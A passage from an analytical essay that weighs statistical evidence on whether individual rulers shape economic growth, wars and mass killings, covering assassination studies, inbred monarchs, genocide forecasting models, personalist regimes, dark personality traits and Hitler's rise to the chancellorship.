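Jones and Olken then divided the leaders by type of regime, using a standard data set that scores countries from autocratic to democratic. The effect came from the 29 autocrats. Their *J* was 1.62, which implies that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. For the 22 democratic leaders, *J* was 1.00, the value expected by chance.

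Constraints also seemed to matter among the autocrats. Growth changed sharply after the deaths of nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but not after the deaths of fifteen who ruled with them. The results were similar for autocracies with and without a legislature. Nine deaths is a very small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that even a dictator's own party can limit what he does, or at least produce a successor much like him.

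Finding an effect in one group and not in the other does not prove that the groups differ, because the second group may be too small for an effect to show. Easterly and Pennings, using growth figures for 1951 to 2014 and a different method, estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed growth by 1.35 points in autocracies and countries in transition, and by 1.04 points in established democracies. They could not rule out that the true values were the same. They also defined democracies differently, counting only countries that had scored highly over the whole period. Given both papers, autocrats probably vary more in their effects than elected leaders do, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

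The wide spread among autocrats includes good results as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe, but might also have constrained Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore. Some development economists have admired "growth-friendly" dictators for this reason. The economist Dani Rodrik's description of autocracy as a "risky gamble" is better, because the results depend heavily on who is in charge.

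A leader's influence on growth is hard to detect because many other things affect growth too. The same tests applied to government policy showed a clear change in inflation after autocrats died, but no convincing change in government spending or trade.

They also showed no unusual change in armed conflict, whether between states or within them. This result is the most relevant to catastrophe, but it is weak. Only 55 of the deaths had conflict data, and wars start and stop so rarely that a sample this small would reveal only a very large effect. The kind of leader may also matter, because someone who dies of illness in old age may already have fought whatever wars he was inclined to fight. His death cannot show what another person would have done when those wars began.

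### Bullets that missed

Assassinations offer more evidence about war, but assassins do not choose their moments at random. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) therefore compares leaders whom assassins killed with leaders whom assassins tried to kill and missed. Both groups were in enough trouble for someone to attack them, and the difference between them was often an accident. In 1939, Hitler escaped a bomb in a Munich beer hall because he left early. Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, survived in 1976 because a grenade bounced off his chest before it exploded. John F. Kennedy was killed by a shot fired at a moving car from 265 feet away.

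Jones and Olken searched three American newspapers for attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. They excluded coups and plots that the authorities discovered in advance. Their main comparison uses only the 251 attempts in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, because whether an attack gets that far may depend on how well the state protects its ruler.

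The method works only if chance decides whether a leader survives an attack. Guns killed the leader about 30 percent of the time and explosives 7 percent, so Jones and Olken adjusted for the type of weapon. They also compared the countries' circumstances in the year before each attack. Democracy, war, the leader's age and time in office, and energy use (a stand-in for income) did not differ significantly between successful and failed attempts. Population did, but one difference among eight comparisons is not surprising. According to *Do Assassinations Change History?*, an NBER summary of the research, the country's situation was largely unrelated to whether the leader lived or died.

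Comparing successful and failed assassination attempts suggests that killing an autocrat can change a country's institutions. This is evidence against the British politician Benjamin Disraeli's claim, made when Lincoln died in 1865, that assassination had never changed the history of the world. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an assassin killed its autocrat than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to happen by lawful or other regular means, and the effects on institutions were still visible ten years later. Killing democratic leaders had no comparable effect.

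The 13-point figure is based on few cases. Even if all 59 leaders killed had been autocrats, it would amount to fewer than eight extra moves to democracy, and many were not autocrats. It is still better evidence than a list of famous murders, because it also takes into account forgotten killings and failed attempts.

The comparison also shows only the difference between killing a leader and failing to kill him. An autocrat who survives may tighten his control, which would make a successful attack appear to help democracy more than it did. To separate the two effects, Jones and Olken compared years with attempts to similar years without any. They attributed most of the difference to the successful killings, with failed attempts having a modest effect in the opposite direction. These estimates are more speculative because attempts do not happen at random. About three-quarters of attempts fail,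 so the small effects of many failures roughly offset the larger effects of a few successes. There is therefore little reason to expect an assassination attempt to advance democracy on average.

Small conflicts grew more intense after a successful assassination than after a failed one. There is somewhat weaker evidence that large wars already in progress ended sooner. The second result would fit cases where a ruler keeps fighting but a successor would settle, as happened in Russia when Peter replaced Elizabeth.

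However, some of the increase in fighting could come from the killing itself rather than the change of leader, since a murder may provoke reprisals or create a martyr. The natural deaths avoid this problem, but they are too few to show much about war. Together, the two studies provide reasonable evidence that individual autocrats affect how their countries are governed, but only tentative evidence that they affect how much their countries fight.

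Averaging can also obscure the cases that matter most. A killing that helped set off a genocide, as many people believe the death of Rwanda's president did in 1994, would count as one of 59 assassinations, with the same weight as one that changed nothing. The comparison excludes the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo in 1914 because he was heir to a throne and did not yet rule.

### Kings who inherited more than a throne

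Studying what changes when a leader dies shows that leaders act differently, but not why. A successor may be more capable than the predecessor or just have different aims. Testing whether capability matters requires comparing rulers who reached the same kind of office by the same route but differed in ability for reasons unrelated to the state of their countries.

Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer found such a situation among European monarchs. Their study, *History's Masters* (*Econometrica*, 2025), covers the major European states from the tenth to the eighteenth century. Monarchs inherited their thrones regardless of ability. Ruling families also married their relatives for generations, and inbreeding tends to reduce cognitive ability. Inbreeding therefore caused some differences in ability among monarchs that did not depend on how well their kingdoms were doing when they were crowned.

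The usual measure of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 1/16 for the child of first cousins whose families are otherwise unrelated, and 1/4 for the child of a brother and sister. Generations of marriages between relatives can make it high even when the parents' immediate relationship is not close. For Charles II of Spain, the last Spanish Habsburg, it was about 1/4, though his parents were uncle and niece.

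Ottinger and Voigtländer took their ratings of rulers' ability from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in the early twentieth century used historians' accounts to grade monarchs and the condition of their states. A historian may call a king able because his kingdom prospered, and the two ratings would then match even if the king had done nothing. Family trees help with this problem because how closely a king's parents were related does not depend on historians' opinions of him.

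Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a certain increase in inbreeding lowers rulers' ability by half a grade on average and their states' performance by 0.4 of a grade. If inbreeding harms the state only by making the ruler less able, then a full grade of ability raises the state's performance by 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8 of a grade. Economists call this an *instrumental variable* method. It uses only the variation in rulers' ability that comes from inbreeding.

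Ottinger and Voigtländer used this method and found that abler rulers made their states perform considerably better, and that ability affected how much territory states gained or lost. A monarch's ability mattered where his power was largely unchecked but had no detectable effect where a parliament constrained him. This agrees with the modern evidence on autocrats, which comes from different centuries and a different method.

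The weak point is the assumption that inbreeding damages states only through a ruler's ability. Inbreeding can also leave a king without children. Charles II of Spain had none, and his death in 1700 led to the War of the Spanish Succession, in which hundreds of thousands of people died. An able king without children might have left the same crisis.

The study is nonetheless unusually direct evidence that ability matters once a person has unchecked power. It does not show how much ability achieves without power, because everyone in it was a monarch. A state's success also does not necessarily mean less harm. A king who conquers his neighbours improves his own state's record, but the neighbours might have been better off if he had been less able.

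### Telling leaders from luck

Even if leaders matter in general, it may be impossible to tell which ones did. Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate each national leader's effect on growth. They took growth under that leader and removed the growth common to the whole region in the same years. They then adjusted for growth under the country's other leaders and discounted the remainder according to how noisy the figures were.

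The discount is large, because growth varies so much from one year to the next. If we ignore lasting differences between countries, the share of a leader's record that we should credit to the leader is

*σ²(leaders) ÷ [σ²(leaders) + σ²(noise) / years in office]*

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points for leaders and 5 points for yearly noise, the share of above-normal growth attributed to a leader who lasts five years is 2.25 / (2.25 + 25/5), or 31 percent. If growth ran 4 points above normal in those years, the best estimate of the leader's contribution is about 1.2 points. The uncertainty range is roughly −1.2 to 3.7, so the leader may not have raised growth at all. If growth averaged 4 points above normal over twenty years, the estimate would be 2.6 points and the range would exclude zero.

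Easterly and Pennings applied the full method to 646 leaders who had held office for at least three years. They could not distinguish the leader's effect on growth from zero in 602 cases (93 percent). Their simulations showed that judging leaders by average growth in office produced larger errors than assuming that all leaders were equally good. Each extra percentage point of average growth corresponded to less than a fifth of a point in the leader's true effect.

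The 44 leaders who did stand out are a surprising group. Seretse Khama, who led Botswana to rapid growth after independence, ranks first, and Amin is near the bottom. But Deng Xiaoping's estimated effect is not distinguishable from zero, because Chinese growth was volatile and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. Dwight Eisenhower ranks among the worst, partly because Europe was booming during his presidency. Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, ranks last. Foreign governments responded to his coup with sanctions that crippled the economy, so the coup may well have caused the collapse, but through their decisions.

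These findings are consistent with the evidence from deaths. Easterly and Pennings estimate that leaders vary in quality by about 1.3 points of growth, close to the earlier 1.5. Researchers can estimate how much leaders differ without being able to tell how good a particular leader was. But if decades of annual figures rarely show whether a particular ruler helped or harmed an economy, a plausible case history of his rule deserves a good deal of suspicion.

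The data on autocrats are also suspect. Easterly and Pennings cite a study that compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night and found that autocracies systematically overstate their growth. When Easterly and Pennings used other sources of growth data, the list of leaders who stood out often changed.

In *Leadership or Luck?*, Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler describe another way to mistake luck for leadership. Leaders serve for consecutive years, and good years tend to follow good years, so leaders can seem important even when they have no effect.

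For example, a country's growth might rise steadily from 1 percent to 9 percent over nine years, for reasons unrelated to politics, while three leaders serve for two, three and four years in turn. Growth would average 1.5 percent under the first, 4 percent under the second and 7.5 percent under the third. The differences between these averages would account for 87.5 percent of the variation in annual growth, and a careless analyst would conclude that the leaders caused most of it.

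Berry and Fowler address this problem by keeping each country's results in their actual order and shuffling the leaders' terms at random many times. They then compare how well the real and shuffled sequences explain the results. If the real sequence does no better, the apparent leader effect is probably luck or a trend. In the example, every order of the three terms gives exactly 87.5 percent, so the real sequence explains the results no better than a shuffled one.

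The test does not require a leader to die, so it can use far more changes of leader than Jones and Olken could. However, it cannot rule out that good or bad times caused the change of leader, and deaths by chance remain better evidence for ruling that out.

### From growth to catastrophe

Catastrophes differ from changes in growth and institutions in more than scale. Easterly and Pennings dropped years in which income per person rose or fell by more than 40 percent, to keep a few extreme figures from distorting their results. This was sensible for their purpose and removed only 0.2 percent of the data. But the largest outliers they list include Rwanda during the genocide of 1994, Lebanon during its civil war and Iraq during the Gulf War, which are the kind of events that a study of catastrophe needs to examine.

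Timing is another problem. Mao Zedong is one of the 57 leaders in the first study, and Chinese growth rose from an average of 1.7 percent a year under him to 5.9 percent afterwards. But he died in 1976, long after the famine of 1959 to 1961. Comparing growth before and after his death can show what his successors did with the China he left them, but not what another leader would have done in 1958, when Mao's colleagues, the state of the party and its options were all different.

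We can also infer little about the worst leaders from the typical size of a leader's effect. If we take the estimate for autocrats at face value, a ruler two standard deviations below average would lower a country's growth by about 4 percentage points a year, leaving it roughly a third poorer after ten years than it would have been under an average ruler. That would be a disaster, but it can't be converted into a number of deaths, because a dictator can kill a minority while the economy grows, and a foolish economic policy can impoverish a country without causing deaths on a large scale.

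The calculation also assumes that leaders' effects follow a bell curve, in which extreme cases are very rare and not much worse than bad ones. Harm from mass killing may not follow that pattern. If a handful of rulers account for most of the deaths, a sample of 57 leaders, or of 251 assassination attempts, could miss all of them at the moment that counted and still give a good estimate of the average leader's effect.

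## Statistics of mass killing, regimes and leaders' personalities

A few events account for most of the people killed in mass violence since 1800. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) counts 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, with a total of 266 million deaths. The ten deadliest killed 181 million people, or 68 percent of the total. They averaged about 18 million deaths each, compared with 800,000 for the other 106. The ten include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, King Leopold II's rule in the Congo, the First World War, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and three separate entries for the Second World War.

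Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. A study could describe the typical mass killing correctly and still explain very few of the deaths.

Hitler, Stalin and Mao ruled during several of the ten, but this is weaker evidence that individuals were decisive than it seems, partly because all three ruled very large populations. The Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of Cambodia's people than Stalin or Mao killed of theirs, and the Cambodian toll is much smaller mainly because Cambodia is a small country. A small difference in the people involved can also lead to a huge outcome, as in Granovetter's example of the rioters. We can use the concentration of deaths to choose which cases to study, but not to judge whether another ruler would have done the same.

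### Regimes and motives

Althaus and co-authors also classified the larger events, those with more than 500,000 deaths, by the type of regime responsible and motive. These events account for 253 million deaths, or 95 percent of the total. They define a totalitarian regime as an authoritarian one that also imposes complete ideological control, mobilises the masses and eliminates almost all private life. They define fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including violence.

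Totalitarian regimes were responsible for 153 million of the deaths (60 percent), authoritarian regimes for 76 million (30 percent) and democracies for less than 3 percent. Non-governmental groups were responsible for the rest. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million deaths (69 percent) and non-fanatical ones for 40 million (16 percent), with about 15 percent in neither category.

The two classifications overlap heavily. Fanatical actors were responsible for 138 million of the 153 million deaths under totalitarian regimes, so the figures can't show whether the ideology or the regime matters more. Althaus and co-authors think the ideology usually comes first, because fanatics need a totalitarian state to get what they want. They point out that Hitler, Lenin, Stalin and Mao were probably fanatics years before they took power, and that Hitler set out his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf*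 in 1925. They are right about the order of events, but many people have held murderous beliefs without ever governing. To explain why these four came to control states, we have to return to war, economic collapse and weak institutions.

Althaus and co-authors judge fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten worst events, meaning that it was among the handful of most important causes. Several causes can meet that standard for the same event, so the 69 percent figure is not the share of victims who would have lived if their killers had been less fanatical. Estimating that share would require guessing what a different government would have done.

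The authors say they are not historians and are unsure about many classifications, and they have published their data and reasoning. Some of the counts are not quite comparable. Those for the Taiping Rebellion, the Congo and the Dungan Revolt (a Muslim rising in north-western China) include deaths from disease and starvation, because records rarely separate these from killings. The authors estimate that violence directly caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese cases. For the twentieth century, they could mostly restrict the count to intentional killing.

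The largest omission is famine that nobody intended. The count includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because of evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse, but leaves out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million deaths) and the famines of British India (25 to 30 million). Adding both would hardly change the totalitarian share, at about 59 percent. But if we blamed the Indian famines on Britain and counted Britain as a democracy, the democratic share would rise from under 3 percent to between 8 and 12 percent. That classification is debatable, because Britain restricted the vote for much of this period and Indians had no say in their government. Still, the low figure for democracies depends partly on counting only intended deaths.

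The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but Althaus and co-authors leave them out, mainly because most of those deaths came before 1800. Starting in 1800 also excludes the Mongol conquests and the early colonisation of the Americas. A commenter on the essay at LessWrong, a discussion forum, argued that these were the greatest atrocities in history and needed little ideology, because the Mongols fought very effectively, European colonisers had better technology, and both took what they could. On this view, a large imbalance of power is the main cause and ideology is often just "the little guy riding on top of the elephant".

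The authors replied that Genghis Khan may have believed he had a divine mandate, and that an overwhelmingly strong state can also keep the peace, as they think the United States did from about 1990 to 2015. In their view, the values of whoever holds the power matter most. The reader's objection seems stronger than the authors allow. Most of Stalin's and Mao's victims were their own subjects, who had almost no means of resisting the state, so these cases involved an extreme imbalance of power as well as fanaticism. We can't tell from these cases which of the two would have been enough alone.

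### Which crises turn into genocide

Most fanatical movements and most autocracies never kill on this scale. To find out what distinguishes those that do, we need to compare them with those that don't.

*No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Of these, 35 led to genocide or to *politicide*, Barbara Harff's term for the destruction of a group because of its political opposition. Harff, a political scientist at the US Naval Academy, left out countries at peace because nearly all genocides since the Second World War had happened during or just after such a crisis. She carried out the study for the Central Intelligence Agency, which wanted an early-warning system after the genocide in Rwanda.

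Harff's definition depends on intent and has no minimum number of deaths. Her list ranges from 3,000 to 4,000 victims in Congo-Kinshasa in the late 1970s to between 1.9 and 3.5 million in Cambodia. Only 15 of its 37 episodes have a lowest estimate of at least 100,000 deaths, so her model covers many events smaller than the catastrophes considered here. The list also starts too late to include Hitler or Stalin.

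Six factors helped to distinguish crises that led to genocide from those that did not. The risk was higher after more years of political upheaval, in countries with an earlier genocide, and under autocracies. It was also higher where the ruling elite came mainly from one ethnic group or held an ideology that justified excluding or eliminating some group. The risk was lower in countries that traded more.

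Harff used logistic regression, in which each factor multiplies the *odds* of genocide, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a crisis has a 10 percent chance of leading to genocide, the odds are 1 to 9. Autocracy multiplies the odds by 3.4, which raises the chance to 27 percent. An exclusionary ideology multiplies them by a further 2.55, which raises the chance to 49 percent.

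Harff's model classified 74 percent of the 126 crises correctly. Always predicting "no genocide" would have been right in 91 cases, or 72 percent, but would have missed all 35 genocides. If the model was equally accurate for both outcomes, it flagged about 26 of the genocides and raised about 24 false alarms. Harff had also used these same cases to build the model, and predicting new ones is usually harder.

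In *New Lessons Learned?*, the political scientist Chad Hazlett (2011) found a more serious problem with the timing of Harff's data. Harff measured conditions in the year before the killing when a crisis led to genocide, but around the start of the crisis when it did not. An analyst watching a crisis unfold can't do the same without knowing when the genocide will begin. The model would also predict about eight times too many genocides if used to forecast the next year, because genocides began in 28 percent of the crises in Harff's data, but fewer than 3.5 percent of the individual crisis years preceded an onset.

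Hazlett re-estimated the model using conditions from the year before each crisis began. The table shows how each factor affects the odds. The number in brackets is the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance alone.

| Factor | Original timing | Corrected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra point of past upheaval | × 1.05 (5%) | × 1.05 (6.5%) |
| Earlier genocide | × 3.4 (9%) | × 1.8 (47%) |
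| Exclusionary ideology | × 2.6 (7%) | × 3.7 (2.2%) |
| Autocracy | × 3.4 (3%) | × 4.6 (0.9%) |
| Elite from one ethnic group | × 2.6 (9%) | × 1.6 (41%) |
| Doubling of trade relative to the economy | × 0.42 (1%) | × 0.34 (0.1%) |

An earlier genocide and an ethnically narrow elite no longer help much to predict which crises will end in genocide. Many countries have such elites and never experience genocide. Autocracy and exclusionary ideology matter more than before, which matches the pattern in the larger events since 1800. Hazlett stresses that a good forecast does not establish a cause, and trade in particular may only reflect something else, such as how closely a country is tied to its neighbours. He also proposes a model that gives more weight to the motives of regimes under threat, and reports that it predicts better, including on cases not used to build it.

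### Who starts the killing

One factor in Harff's model, the ideology of the ruling elite, is a fact about a fairly small number of people, although the model is usually called structural. In *Final Solutions*, the political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues that the impetus for mass killing usually comes from a small group of powerful leaders, who often need no active support from the wider society. In his account, these leaders turn to mass killing as a strategy to achieve their most important aims or to defeat what threatens them. He defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 non-combatants within five years, and looks at communist regimes, ethnic genocides and wars against guerrillas.

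Valentino argues against the view that genocide grows out of deep hatred between neighbours or a generally violent culture. If he is right, we can't infer from the number of dead how many people wanted the killing. Enough armed men who follow orders and a population that ignores the killing may be enough for genocide to occur. Tolstoy's cone of soldiers is still necessary, but it can be much smaller than the nation.

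The two accounts are largely compatible. Harff compares crises to find where mass killing is likely, while Valentino asks who decides on it once a country is in trouble. A long civil war may give a government a reason to destroy the villages that feed the rebels, and autocracy may mean that nobody can stop the government, but someone still has to choose the policy. But Harff's data can't test whether leaders are necessary, because she counts only killings that the authorities or a rival claimant to power directed or condoned. She leaves out the killing of Ibos in northern Nigeria in 1966, for example, because private groups carried it out without the government's complicity.

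Valentino's argument also supports the idea of a uniquely dangerous individual less than it might seem to. If mass killing is a strategy for solving a particular problem, other leaders with the same aims and problem might choose it too.

Valentino concludes that, to prevent mass killing, outsiders should concentrate on disarming the leaders and small groups responsible and removing them from power. This should work if the likely successors have different aims, or if removal also takes away the means to kill. It is less promising when a dozen officers share the same plan, and trying to remove a frightened government may strengthen the motive Valentino describes.

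Current forecasts rely mostly on conditions in each country. The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, where Valentino teaches, ranks countries every year by the risk that a new mass killing will begin within two years. Its threshold for a mass killing is 1,000 civilian deaths in a year, much lower than Valentino's. The project fits a statistical model to decades of data on about thirty variables, including population, infant mortality, armed conflict and past mass killings. By its own assessment, about two-thirds of the countries where a new mass killing began had been among the thirty at highest risk. Most countries on such a list have no new mass killing in the two years. The ranking is useful for deciding where to send diplomats and observers, but it was not designed to identify the individuals who will order a killing.

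### Regimes built around one man

An autocratic leader's freedom to act on personal choices depends heavily on whether a party or one man rules. The political scientist Jessica Weeks distinguished these two kinds of regime in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), a study of which dictatorships start international conflicts. She classified regimes by whether other members of the elite could punish or remove the leader, and by whether civilians or soldiers were in charge.

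She distinguishes four kinds of regime. In a *machine*, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, civilian elites can remove the leader. In a *junta*, such as the one that ruled Argentina in the early 1980s, military elites can. *Bosses* and *strongmen* are civilian and military rulers whom nobody around them can safely restrain. Political scientists call these regimes *personalist*, and Saddam Hussein's Iraq is a standard example.

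Weeks examined pairs of countries in each year from 1946 to 1999 to see whether one had started a military dispute with the other, from a threat of force up to a war. Bosses, strongmen and juntas all started more disputes than machines, which were about as restrained as democracies. This suggests that something besides elections can restrain leaders, perhaps colleagues who can dismiss them after a failed war.

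She gives several reasons why a personalist ruler might be more aggressive. He is less likely to lose office if a war goes badly, and advisers who fear him may not warn him that it will. Men who fight their way to absolute power may also be unusually ambitious and unusually confident that force works. Only this last reason concerns the ruler's character, since the others would apply to almost anyone in the post.

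The comparison is limited as evidence about catastrophe because most military disputes kill few people or none, and the data begin after Hitler's death. A ruler planning a war may also purge his rivals first, so the lack of constraint may be partly a result of his aggression. But the finding fits well with Jones and Olken's tentative evidence that an autocrat's identity matters less when he rules with a party.

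### The dark tetrad

If nobody can restrain a ruler, his character could matter a great deal. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe the most worrying characters in terms of four traits that psychologists call the *dark tetrad*:

- *Machiavellianism* is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own benefit, with indifference to morality.
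- *Narcissism* is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with an excessive need for admiration.
- *Psychopathy* combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt.
- *Sadism* is taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

The traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree. Althaus and Baumann focus on people who have them to an extreme degree, and they think Hitler, Stalin and Mao all did. Stalin turned on old friends and gave detailed instructions for torture. Hitler ordered that the men who tried to kill him in 1944 be hanged slowly, and Albert Speer, his armaments minister, later recalled that Hitler loved watching the film of it. Mao is said to have enjoyed watching torture. All three built enormous cults around themselves.

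Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Speer spent decades after the war improving his own reputation by making Hitler look worse. The story about Mao comes from Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography, and many specialists have criticised its use of sources. The conclusion that the three men were ruthless and vain does not depend on either source, but a diagnosis of sadism might.

Althaus and Baumann raise most of the important objections themselves. Historians and journalists probably notice cruelty more readily in a leader who has killed millions, and overlook it in one who has done some good. Even if cruel leaders have done more harm, political instability or extremist ideology might explain most of it. They also say the evidence is fairly weak that malevolent leaders worsen wider risks, such as war between great powers.

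Instability could produce the correlation. If civil wars tend to bring ruthless people to power, because scrupulous rivals lose, and also make mass killing more likely under any ruler, then cruel rulers would preside over more killing even if their cruelty had no effect. Power may also corrupt rulers. Twenty years of flattery and justified fear of assassination could make an ordinary politician grandiose and vindictive, so that the traits we see at the end of his rule were not there at the beginning. Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that dark traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic, which counts against this, but the people in such studies have not usually had absolute power.

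Ideology is the hardest factor to separate from personality. People with dark traits are more likely to support political violence, and Althaus and co-authors note that leaders of fanatical movements almost always have such traits, though many of their followers are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Hitler, Stalin and Mao had both the traits and the beliefs, so we can't tell from them which contributed more to the killing. Rulers with only one of the two would be more informative. Idi Amin was plainly cruel but had little doctrine, and Harff estimates that between 50,000 and 400,000 people died under him. This suggests that a cruel ruler can kill a great many people without an elaborate ideology, although one case is weak evidence.

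The traits are clearly not sufficient for killing on Stalin's scale. Althaus and Baumann's list of malevolent dictators also includes Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania and the Duvalier regime in Haiti, which were brutal but killed far fewer people. They contrast the dictators on this list with autocrats who did relatively well and seem to have been kinder, including Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. This is suggestive, but we mostly know these men through accounts by people who already knew how their reigns turned out.

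A cruel person also needs other qualities to gain power. A common checklist for psychopathy has one group of items on cruelty, grandiosity and manipulation, and another on impulsiveness and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because he can plan and can hide his character. Self-control counts as a capability in this report, and it matters most while a future dictator still depends on people who could stop him.

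### What a sound test would need

A fair test of the personality theory would rate rulers on evidence from before they took power, and the raters would not know what happened afterwards. They might read letters, school reports and the recollections of early colleagues, with names and dates removed. Questionnaires would be of little use even for living politicians, since a clever manipulator can see which answers to give. The test would also have to include little-known dictators, and compare rulers who faced similar crises and had similar armies and parties behind them.

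Testing whether autocrats with strong dark traits are more likely to commit mass killings would require a large sample. Suppose 20 percent of ordinary autocrats commit a mass killing, and 40 percent of those with strong dark traits do. Researchers would need about 80 rulers of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the true rates were 5 and 10 percent, they would need more than 400 of each. These numbers assume accurate personality ratings, which researchers are unlikely to get from old letters, and they apply only to whether a mass killing happens. Estimating personality's effect on the death toll would be harder still, because a few events account for most of the deaths.

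Cruel rulers may be more likely to come to power in unstable countries, and even a large comparison would not solve this problem. The best solution would be to find cases where chance decided between a crueller and a milder candidate, much as the study of inbred monarchs relied on accidents of birth. Rulers' sudden deaths could provide such cases if researchers had rated both the ruler and the likely successors beforehand.

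Althaus and Baumann had no such test for Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They wrote that a more rigorous analysis would be valuable but difficult, because it is hard to judge the personality of people long dead. One of the closer studies they cite, Gallagher and Allen (2014), found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Those presidents were elected, were constrained by courts and Congress, and were deciding on military action rather than massacre. The study gives some reason to think that character affects how readily a leader turns to violence, but it can't be used to estimate how many of Stalin's victims would have survived under a kinder leader.

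## Nazi Germany: one man's will or a system's momentum

Hitler's cruelty and vanity do not explain how he came to govern Germany or why so many people did what he wanted. His career led to three outcomes: his appointment as chancellor in 1933, a European war in 1939, and the murder of about six million Jews. Someone else in his place might have brought about one of these without the others.

### How Hitler got the chancellorship

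Conditions in Germany gave an extremist party a chance to take power. Many Germans resented the Treaty of Versailles, which took territory from Germany after the First World War, limited its army to 100,000 men and demanded reparations. By early 1933 the depression had put about six million people out of work. The republic was already barely functioning as a democracy. From 1930 its chancellors relied on emergency decrees from President Hindenburg because they had no dependable majority in the Reichstag, the national parliament. After July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists, who both wanted to end the republic, together held more than half the seats.

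These conditions made the collapse of democracy likely, but they do not explain why Hitler took power in January 1933, when his party was in decline. Henry Turner's *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) tries to answer this question. According to The New York Review of Books' review, the Nazis had lost two million votes and 34 seats the previous November. They were short of money, and many members were unhappy that Hitler refused to join any government he did not lead. Gregor Strasser, who ran the party organisation, resigned in December. The economy was also beginning to recover, so the Nazis might have done even worse in another election.

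Franz von Papen, who had been chancellor until November, rescued Hitler. Papen blamed his fall on his successor, General Kurt von Schleicher, and wanted revenge. On 4 January he met Hitler at a banker's house in Cologne. They agreed to replace Schleicher's government with a coalition of Nazis and conservatives, but not on who would lead it. Papen then told Hindenburg, falsely, that Hitler had stopped demanding the chancellorship, and Hindenburg let the talks continue behind Schleicher's back. Hitler would not give way, so Papen set about persuading everyone else to accept him as chancellor. He won Hindenburg over by letting him believe that Hitler would govern through parliament, without emergency decrees. When a fellow conservative warned him about Hitler, Papen replied that within two months they would have Hitler squealing in a corner.

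Schleicher did little to save himself. He needed Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag before it could vote him out, and on 23 January he learned that Hindenburg was unwilling. Turner thinks Schleicher could have asked for a longer recess instead, which might have kept him in office until the spring. He repeated his request on 28 January, Hindenburg refused, and Schleicher's government fell. Rumours of an army coup then hurried the other conservatives into an agreement, and Hindenburg swore Hitler in on 30 January.

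Turner believes that a more determined Schleicher could have set up an authoritarian military regime that would have spared Europe the Holocaust and the Second World War. The reviewer is sceptical. Turner concedes that the generals would have fought Poland to change the eastern border, and they resented much else in the Treaty of Versailles. The Nationalist party, their most likely supporters, had been hostile to Jews since the 1890s. Turner has good evidence that Hindenburg need not have appointed Hitler in January 1933, but he can only guess how a military regime would have behaved over the next twelve years.

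Hitler was hard to replace in his insistence on the chancellorship. He turned down the vice-chancellorship when Hindenburg offered it in August 1932. Strasser wanted the party to accept a share of power, as most politicians with a shrinking party would have done. Hitler's refusal looked like a blunder until Papen helped make him chancellor. Germany would probably have had some kind of authoritarian government without Hitler, but a Nazi dictatorship depended on his stubbornness and on the misjudgements of about half a dozen other men.

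### Speeches and votes

Papen wanted Hitler as a partner because millions of people voted for the Nazis. The party's share of the vote grew from less than 3 percent in 1928 to more than 37 percent in July 1932, and many people at the time credited Hitler's speeches. Several German states had banned him from speaking in public in 1925 because they feared his effect on crowds.

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether Hitler's speeches won votes. They identified 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his public speaking, and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They compared changes in the vote in counties within ten kilometres of an appearance with changes in similar counties farther away.

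Hitler chose populous places, closely fought districts and, once he began campaigning by plane in April 1932, places near airfields, so simply comparing the counties he visited with those he didn't would have been misleading. Selb and Munzert therefore matched each county he visited with an unvisited one that he had been about as likely to visit. They also took account of speeches by Joseph Goebbels, the party's other leading speaker, and left out counties next to the ones Hitler visited, because people there might have travelled to hear Hitler.

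Their method, called *difference-in-differences*, compares changes in vote share rather than levels. In an invented example, the Nazi share rises from 18 to 37 percent in a county Hitler visits and from 15 to 34 percent in a matched county. Both shares rise by 19 points, so the estimated effect of the visit is zero, even though the visited county has the higher Nazi share at both elections.

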